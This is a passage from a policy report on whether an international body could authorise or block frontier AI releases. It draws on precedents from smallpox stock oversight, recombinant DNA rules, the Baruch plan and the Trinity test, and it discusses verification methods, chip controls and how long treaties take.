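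On paper, the UN Security Council already has more power over a release than either of them. A decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members and no veto from the United States, China, France, Britain or Russia. If the Council found that a release threatened international peace, it could order every country to block the release or to cut off a developer that went ahead. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could similarly order every country to require a license for open-weight releases of models that could help build such weapons.

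The Council hasn't done anything of the kind for AI. When it met to discuss AI on 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that all its members could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, ChannelNews reported. He also wanted common tests, incident reports, and a way for countries to see what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments. These measures would give a future authority the information it needs, but none of them would require a developer to get permission before releasing a system.

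### Collective decisions and coordinated ones

The table compares what each design would let its members decide together. "Open" means that the proposal doesn't settle the point.

| Design | Members and voting rule | Trigger | What it may decide | If a country or firm ignores it | Collective authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | States; votes open | A country's laws or regulator fall short | Whether to certify the country | Trade restrictions on the country | No, coordinates national regulators |
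| OpenAI's 2023 authority | Open | Capability or computing threshold | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | Open | Yes, but with no agreed voting rule |
| September 2026 call | UN member states; votes open | Capability threshold | Standards and meetings | Open | No, coordinates states |
| Framework convention (Singapore) | UN member states; votes open | Open | Open | Open | Not yet clear |
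| "Technological stability" body (Carney) | Open | Open | Would help set rules and limits | Open | Not yet clear |
| Paris Call | Six states and several companies at signing; no vote on releases | Evaluations and serious incidents | Common tests and reporting | No sanctions announced | No, coordinates states and firms |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states; votes open | Any advanced AI development | Training, internal use and release | Open, beyond a ban in member states | Yes |
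| Draft superintelligence agreement | Coalition led by the US and China; both needed in practice | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Whether to lift or change the ban | Sanctions, and force in extreme cases | Yes, for training |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States; voting rule unclear | None announced | Cooperation and common rules | No known penalty | No, coordinates states |
| Altman's 2026 forum | Open | Open | Testing standards and analysis | Open | No, coordinates states |
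| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members may join the Dialogue | Regular reports and meetings | Scientific findings and summaries | Nothing | No, advises states |

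## How have committees authorised dangerous technologies before?

No international body yet approves or blocks AI releases, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other technologies. Committees have decided whether laboratories may keep the smallpox virus, which genes biologists may splice together and whether the first atomic bomb was safe to test. In 1946 governments also debated creating an authority to run the world's most dangerous nuclear plants, but failed to create it.

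### The last stocks of smallpox

Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, but some laboratories kept frozen samples of the virus. Seventy-five laboratories held samples in 1975, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. By 1984 all but two had destroyed or handed over their samples. The last known stocks are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

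The World Health Assembly, in which each WHO member state has one vote, decides whether the two laboratories may keep the smallpox virus. An expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, reviews each proposed experiment with the live virus. A scientist in Atlanta who wants to test a drug on the virus must submit the study to this committee and wait for WHO's approval. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) lists ten ongoing projects that the committee assessed and WHO officials approved in 2018. The work must take place in a maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. Other laboratories may hold no more than 20% of the virus's DNA, and nobody may try to make live virus from DNA.

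No other global committee has come as close to authorising a dangerous technology case by case, although the Assembly's resolutions are legally only recommendations.

The World Health Assembly has found it much harder to decide whether the smallpox virus should exist. WHO first planned to destroy the stocks by 1993, according to Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks*, but later moved the deadline to 1999 and then to 2002. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009) attributes the delays partly to fear that a few countries had secretly kept samples for use as weapons. The Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) then authorised "further, temporary" retention with no end date.

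Until 2002, the laboratories holding smallpox virus were supposed to destroy it by a deadline unless the World Health Assembly agreed on an extension. The Assembly's resolution that year removed the deadline, so if governments can't agree on a new date, the laboratories keep the virus.

African governments pressed in 2006 for a new deadline for destroying the smallpox virus, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011), and the World Health Assembly planned to settle the matter in 2011. Lim (2011) describes that meeting in *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction*, written for the Third World Network, a campaign group that wanted the virus destroyed. The United States and more than 20 other countries proposed keeping the stocks and reviewing the research five years later. Iran, speaking for 22 countries, wanted a fixed date for destruction, as did China and Thailand.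 Iran asked for any vote to be secret, which might have protected small countries from the heavy American lobbying that Lim reports. Instead of voting, fifty countries negotiated behind closed doors for more than five hours, failed to agree and put the question off until 2014.

In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the smallpox virus for further research, on the committee's advice, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives 2029 as the latest date for the next review. The research has had benefits, including tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, which American regulators approved in 2018. But the experts who judge whether more research is necessary have often been close to the people who do it. Lim found that every chapter of the scientific review before the 2011 meeting had an author who worked with the American or Russian smallpox programme. A panel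 of independent experts saw no compelling reason to keep the virus.

The Assembly has refused a powerful member at least once. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reported that in 2004 the committee voted to let researchers insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to speed up the search for drugs. The United States, the Assembly's strongest member, had proposed this. Many governments objected, and in 2007 the Assembly banned genetic engineering of the virus. The ban overruled the Assembly's own experts as well as the United States, though the Americans lost only a faster way of testing drugs.

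The two laboratories seem mostly to have obeyed WHO's rules, but some research was done, and some virus kept, outside its control. *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research* (Lim, 2007) describes experiments at Sandia, an American government laboratory, which put synthetic smallpox genes into other organisms without WHO's permission. Sandia argued that the rules didn't cover synthetic genes. In 2014 workers at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. WHO staff watched the vials being destroyed. Inspections have also fallen behind schedule. They are due every two years, but WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* has none for the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

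The arrangement faced its hardest test in 2026, after the United States left WHO on 22 January (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). In March a group of senators asked the administration whether it would still recognise WHO's oversight of the American stock, and warned that Russia might stop complying if the United States did (letter published by Senator Kaine's office, 2026). A WHO team inspected the Atlanta laboratory as usual from 27 April to 1 May and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). The arrangement has therefore continued for at least one inspection after one of the two countries it mainly governs left WHO.

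WHO can supervise smallpox virus research partly because only two declared sites and a handful of research teams are involved, and hardly anyone could make money from the virus itself. The arrangement also lets the United States and Russia keep their stocks, which is what they want most. WHO has never had to take the virus from a country that refused to give it up.

Technology is now weakening the first of these advantages. In 2016 the committee learnt that a Canadian team had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The project cost about $100,000. Someone with similar skills might be able to make smallpox without access to the stocks in Atlanta or Novosibirsk.

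### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists worldwide to postpone some experiments with it. They worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California, with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

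Asilomar had no power to enforce this, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could, because it paid for much of American biology. It had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to advise its director, who made the decisions. In 1976 the NIH published guidelines based on the committee's work.

The guidelines sorted experiments into classes. A scientist who wanted to put random pieces of mouse DNA into the bacterium *E. coli* needed a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment, and a strain too weak to survive well outside the laboratory. A committee at her university checked the arrangements. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the release of altered organisms outdoors. A 1978 revision let the director make exceptions after the national committee had discussed them.

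NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, whatever scientists put into it. NIH researchers then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, under the highest level of containment. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA didn't infect the animals. By 1980 scientists could do most experiments with the standard strain, including the one with mouse DNA, in an ordinary laboratory.

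The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial and scientific competition influenced the loosening as much as the evidence did. She may be partly right, since the new biotechnology companies were lobbying hard by then. But no known epidemic has come from this kind of work in the decades since, so the loosening seems to have been correct, whatever the reasons for it.

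Legitimacy was a problem from the start. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In 1978 the government enlarged the advisory committee and gave about a third of the seats to people outside the laboratory sciences.

The committee had power over scientists because NIH funded their work. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without the required approvals, and NIH took away some of his grants. Companies that took no grants did not face this penalty. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to industry but passed none. NIH invited companies to register voluntarily, and several did. Eli Lilly, for instance, sought NIH's approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in large tanks. Taking part probably reassured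 customers and local authorities, but a company that disagreed with the committee could legally have gone ahead.

Local law filled the gap in at least one place. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study them. The panel recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. In 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone within its limits, including companies.

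The committee gradually lost its work to other regulators. It gave up its power to approve gene therapy trials in 1997 because the government's drug regulator was already reviewing them. In 2019, NIH replaced it with a body that has a broader advisory role. Unusually for a committee, it ended more or less because the danger it was set up to address turned out to be small.

### The authority that never existed

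In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had 12 member countries. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, such as enriching uranium. It would license and inspect the rest, such as small research reactors. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

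Much of the plan came from an earlier report by a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that enriches uranium for electricity can also enrich it for weapons, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. If the authority alone could enrich uranium, inspectors wouldn't need to guess, because any other enrichment plant would be a violation.

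Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape them. The Soviet Union refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and oblige countries to destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would enforce the ban itself, and the veto would remain in place.

The Soviet leaders had understandable reasons to refuse. Countries friendly to the United States had most of the votes in the UN and would probably have dominated the authority. The authority would have controlled part of the Soviet economy, and its inspectors would have travelled through a very secretive country. The Americans would have kept their bombs until they were satisfied with the controls, and they tested two of them in the Pacific that July. The Soviet Union had its own bomb project, which the plan would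 have ended before it produced anything.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That majority was larger than any voting rule discussed earlier would require, except unanimity. But the vote achieved nothing because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

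How much the veto mattered is uncertain. Acheson thought Baruch's penalties would almost certainly drive the Soviet Union away and would add nothing, since a serious violation would mean a crisis or a war whatever the treaty said. But Stalin wanted a bomb and hated inspection, so he would probably have refused Acheson's version too.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has lasted because it asks for much less. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to check that none goes missing. The agency's statute lets it approve reactor designs only to ensure that they serve no military purpose, and only in projects it assists or where the countries involved have asked. In ordinary inspections it examines designs without approving them. Many countries get technical help in return for letting inspectors in. The 1968 treaty on which most inspections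 are now based also let the five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 keep them.

### Physicists and the atmosphere

A year before Baruch's speech, American physicists decided on their own whether to risk killing everyone on Earth. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the atomic bomb, had suggested that its heat might set off nuclear reactions in the air. If the reactions spread, they would burn the whole atmosphere.

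His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this couldn't happen, and other physicists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, checked the calculation during the war. On 16 July 1945 they tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the explosion known as Trinity. No known record shows anyone asking the president, Congress or any scientist outside the secret project whether the risk was acceptable.

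Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report dated August 1946, so the physicists may not have reasoned in exactly the same way before the test. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. For the burning to spread, hot air must produce energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes.

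When unsure of a number, the three physicists chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that fast-moving nuclei reacted every time they touched. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. In their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started".

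The margin was fairly thin at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. By the report's figures, this would require completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

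This was good work, and later calculations confirmed it. But the paper concluded that its argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable". Teller had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

In 1954 Los Alamos badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb it was testing, Castle Bravo. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the expected five or six million, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An outside reviewer might have missed the reaction too, but would have shared fewer of the designers' assumptions.

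The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had been willing to go ahead only if the chance of that was below about three in a million. Bethe insisted that the reaction had never been possible, so perhaps nobody ever used such a limit. If they had, they would have been accepting about 7,000 deaths on average, since the world had about 2.3 billion people. Physicists could not have calculated whether that risk was acceptable. Some people might have accepted it to end a war that was killing more than 7,000 people a day. Others would have objected that the figure left out every future generation, or that people in neutral countries had never agreed to the risk.

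One outsider objected, though only after Trinity. In March 1946, before the Pacific tests, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that nuclear physics wasn't his field, but thought there was a very weak case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe. Officials passed his letter to Leslie Groves, the general in charge, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

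### When approval held, and which conditions AI meets

The smallpox and gene-splicing committees could both refuse permission and usually expect people to obey. Most of the difference between them and Baruch's authority seems to come from how much each required others to give up. A biologist who had to wait lost a few months, and the United States lost the use of a convenient marker gene, but the Soviet Union would have had to go without the bomb.

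AI is much closer to the bomb in this respect. Developers earn their income from frontier models, and governments want the same models for hacking and defence. A committee with the power to forbid any release would be asking both for a sacrifice that the smallpox committee has never demanded. It might do better to start with narrow refusals, such as a ban on open weights for models that can help design pathogens. The Assembly did something similar when it banned genetic engineering but let other research continue.

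It also helps if the dangerous thing is in a few known places. AI partly meets this condition, since only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they usually keep the weights on their own computers. Unpublished weights are rather like the smallpox stocks of 1984. Cheaper training, like the synthesis of horsepox, could let people make for themselves what they once had to get from a guarded site.

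NIH could also withhold funding that scientists needed. No AI committee has comparable leverage yet. The leading developers raise their own money, like the early biotechnology firms, which followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Cambridge's ordinance is therefore a better precedent for AI developers than the guidelines are.

The gene-splicing rules could start strict and then loosen because scientists learnt how dangerous the work was from small, contained experiments. Developers can learn something similar about misuse from the staged release of a hosted model. But thousands of biologists used the same weakened strain of *E. coli*, so what one laboratory learnt about it applied to all the others. A good record for one AI model is much weaker evidence that its more capable successor will be safe. An AI committee might therefore have to keep its rules strict for longer, or loosen them only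 for models no more capable than those it had already watched in use.

None of the working committees fully separated the people who wanted approval from those who gave it, and at Los Alamos they were the same people. AI developers in 2026 are more open than Los Alamos was, since outside evaluators examine some of their models and the public knows about the danger. But Konopinski and his colleagues could choose the worst plausible value for each number, add up the energy and show that a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere would die out. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for an AI model.

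## Could an international body make its decisions stick?

The committee that oversees the smallpox virus monitors only two laboratories, and the countries that own them have usually cooperated. A body that ruled on AI releases would have fewer advantages. It might refuse permission for a model and then find that the developer's government had never joined, that inspectors couldn't tell which model the developer was running, that nobody could punish a breach, or that customers had already been using the model for a month.

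### Which countries would take part?

President Trump has ruled out American membership for now. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The United States probably has more to lose from a shared decision than any other country. Its companies make most of the leading models, and its government can already restrict them on its own, as it did with Fable 5 in June. In an international body it would be one voter among several. In return it would get a say over models released elsewhere. That is worth little while Americans think they are well ahead, but it would be worth more if Chinese developers caught up. A future president might therefore be more willing to join, though joining by treaty would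 still need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

China sounds more willing. A foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China risks little by taking that position, because it has a veto in the Security Council and the General Assembly can't bind anyone. But under an authority with real powers, China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and its developers might have to stop publishing weights, which is how many of them win users abroad. In return, China would gain a say over American models that could attack Chinese networks.

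In September the US and Chinese governments held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

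The dialogue has produced little so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

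Just before the Shenzhen meeting, observers were still asking what would count as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

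A hotline would still be useful. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if agents from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, American officials would need a quick way to explain that it wasn't a deliberate attack. For release decisions, exchanging testing methods matters more, because two countries can't judge a model together until they accept the same evidence.

Other governments want different things from cooperation. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves, but also said that France intends to join the race to build them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused technology companies of bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried more about who would share in the benefits. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that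 draws up a single set of global standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The European Union is divided on whether it needs more than its AI Act. The president of the European Commission signed the September call for an international institution, but the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

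Most of these countries would give up less than the United States or China, because they have fewer frontier developers to protect.

| | Would gain | Would give up |
|---|---|---|
| France | A say over American and Chinese models | Some freedom for Mistral AI, its leading developer |
| Britain | A right to test models, instead of a favour | Part of its special role as a tester and go-between |
| Brazil | A vote on models that its companies can't yet build | Some cheap open-weight models, if the body refused them |
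| South Korea | Influence over who gets its memory chips and why | Chip sales to any country under sanctions |

### What would an inspector have to check?

Suppose the body lets a developer offer a model to vetted hospitals with its safeguards on, but forbids publishing the weights. To check compliance, an inspector would have to know where the developer's large computers are, what they are running, and whether the hospitals are getting the model the body tested.

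Large computers are hard to hide. The research organisation Epoch AI already tracks the biggest AI data centres with satellite pictures and building permits. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. But a cluster of 16 chips, the size above which the draft superintelligence agreement would require registration, draws only about 22 kilowatts, as much as seven electric kettles. Inspectors would have to find clusters that small through sales records, customs data or informers.

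Software can also help to show roughly where a chip is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such software, which customers could choose to install. It relies partly on timing. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Beijing. However, the owner could leave the chip in Singapore and rent it over the internet to somebody in Beijing. Governments may also distrust the software. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that chips it sold to China contained backdoors.

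It is harder to find out what a chip is doing, because developers and armies don't want foreigners to see their models. To get round this, Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it on a computer that both sides trusted and compare the results with the fingerprints. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those 1,000 about 95% of the time.

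*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could confidentially verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One example is a rule allowing states to deploy powerful models widely only after someone has judged the risks manageable. The paper identifies six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat might have to defeat several of these at once. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

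In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, but nobody has a firm timetable. Governments could protect whistleblowers as soon as they passed the necessary laws. Devices that attach to existing chips could plausibly be ready within a few years if somebody paid for the work. Features built into new chips would take longer, because chips take years to design and data centres would keep using older ones for years afterwards.

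Inspectors can already check whether published weights are the ones they tested. They run the approved file through a standard function that produces a short code called a hash. Anyone can do the same with the published file and compare the two hashes, which would differ if even one number in the file had been changed.

A hosted model's file stays on the developer's computers, so inspectors have to work from the model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which a checker with a copy of the approved model repeats some of the same requests, using the same random settings, and compares the results. Small differences between computers cause a few mismatches, but a changed model causes many more. The method needed about 300 tokens of output to reliably detect a model that had been compressed to save money. The result is promising, but no inspectorate is known to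 have used the method to enforce an agreement. It also wouldn't show whether the developer had loosened a separate filter, so inspectors would have to check the safeguards as well.

METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can get close access to a developer that agrees to it. But an agreement between rival governments would need inspectors who could catch a developer and its government working together to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. The first relies on audits over a limited period, and the fourth on continuous checks that would withstand deception. Rival governments would need something like the fourth, which is well beyond current practice.

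Containment rules are much easier to check than some others. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI that is skilled at hacking and to keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, CNA reported. An inspector can look for cables and radio links without seeing the model, so a body that started with containment could begin work before the more ambitious methods were ready.

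### Chips, markets and sanctions

An international body would need a way to respond when it caught someone breaking its rules. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call has no announced penalties and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta haven't signed it.

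The best available way to enforce an international body's decisions is to restrict the supply of chips. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. The fast memory used with the chips comes mostly from South Korea. A handful of governments could therefore stop a country from buying what it needs to train larger models. The effect would be gradual, since the country could keep using the chips it already had.

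Some of these governments already cooperate on supply. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI. They plan five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relayed a report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would soon join. Taiwan was not among the first ten signatories. A group like this could cut off chips to a country that ignored a release decision, though the declaration itself doesn't cover releases.

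Chip controls are hard to use as a penalty because the United States also uses them to stay ahead of China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore among the countries whose chip imports now need licences, although Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. A penalty encourages a country to obey only if obeying would end it. If China expects to lose access to the best chips whatever it releases, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to hold a model back.

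Smuggling weakens chip controls further. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China may eventually not need smuggled chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

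The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance also keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that performs as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need a tenth as many in a little over two years. A body that controlled only the largest clusters would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more places.

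Open-weight models shorten the delay that any refusal can achieve. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In September 2026 the leading closed model scored 58 on an index of general ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its leading open-weight model. That gap is clear, but it doesn't translate directly into months. If the body refused a closed model and an open one with the same dangerous ability arrived three months later, the refusal would have delayed the danger by only three months. A body that included the United States but not China, where many of the strongest open models come from, would often have this problem.

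Theft could make the delay even shorter. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, though he offers no direct evidence. Anyone who stole the weights of a model that had been refused release could run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it.

Members could also close their markets to a developer that released a system after being refused permission. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It banned members from buying those chemicals from countries that stayed out, and every country in the UN eventually joined. But manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell, whereas a frontier model has no full substitute. Losing market access would also matter little to a developer that gives its model's weights away and earns nothing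 from them.

Broader sanctions have a mixed record. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that sanctions had at least partly worked in 34% of 204 cases, and in about half of those with modest aims. Other scholars think they counted too many cases as successes. The book's results suggest that sanctions by members might get a government to stop one developer from publishing one set of weights, but are unlikely to make it give up frontier AI.

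### Weeks between releases, years for a treaty

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Seventeen days later, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra 69 days after that. International agreements take far longer. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN's scientific panel on AI and appointed its members 17 months later. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before they began signing it in January 1993, and it took over four more years to come into force.

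This comparison is slightly unfair, because countries have to negotiate a treaty only once. A body that already exists can act quickly. The UN Security Council, for example, condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. So the body's members could agree in advance on the slow matters, such as who votes and what counts as dangerous, and leave only the decision about each model for later.

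The body would also need authority to update its own rules. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The change needs a two-thirds vote, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries. After six months, the new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, without another round of ratification by national parliaments. A six-month delay would be reasonable for changing a test, though too slow for a decision about a single model.

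If developers released 30 frontier models a year, as in the earlier example of a national agency, the body would get a new case about every 12 days. Ministers couldn't meet that often, so permanent technical staff would have to clear the ordinary models and send only the few difficult ones to the member governments.

An automatic threshold could start the process without a meeting, even if the members were quarrelling about something else. For example, a developer whose model broke into a realistic hospital network during tests would have to notify the body and wait. But developers can game a threshold, so the staff would also need some power to call in a model that hadn't crossed one.

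The staff could also provisionally hold back a model, perhaps for 14 days, while member governments examined the evidence. For a hosted model, the hold could lapse if the members failed to agree, since the developer could still withdraw the model later. For open weights, the hold should probably continue until the members reached a decision. Otherwise a country that wanted the release could get it by delaying the meeting.

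Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if one member demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an ally of the accused country can't block it by stalling. However, no member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because it seemed too hostile. AI inspections would need to be routine, so that requesting one didn't amount to an accusation.

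An international body could decide quickly and still be ignored. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The next day the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. Similarly, an international AI body could within hours order a developer to hold a release, but the developer could still publish the model's weights the same day unless national law already required it to obey.

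### Starting with the countries that host developers

One reply to this pessimism is that the first agreement could start with two countries rather than 193. The United States and China host nearly all of the leading developers, so a deal between them would cover most frontier releases. They could then add the few other countries with serious developers, such as France, and admit the rest later. Fewer parties would have less to negotiate and could more easily see whether the others were complying.

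Bank regulation developed in this way. Central banks from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee in 1974, and in 1988 it agreed on how much capital international banks should hold. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. Most of them had no part in writing it, but their banks wanted to do business with foreigners who expected them to meet it. Customers abroad might likewise insist on AI models that the small group had reviewed.

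An international body would have to include rivals to work. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the AI supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a club of American partners can't make decisions for Chinese developers. Such a club could coordinate its members' rules, but it would also give China a reason to build a rival club.

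A quarrel about tariffs could also end an agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI releases, if the same officials were negotiating both. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and their disputes over chips remain unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

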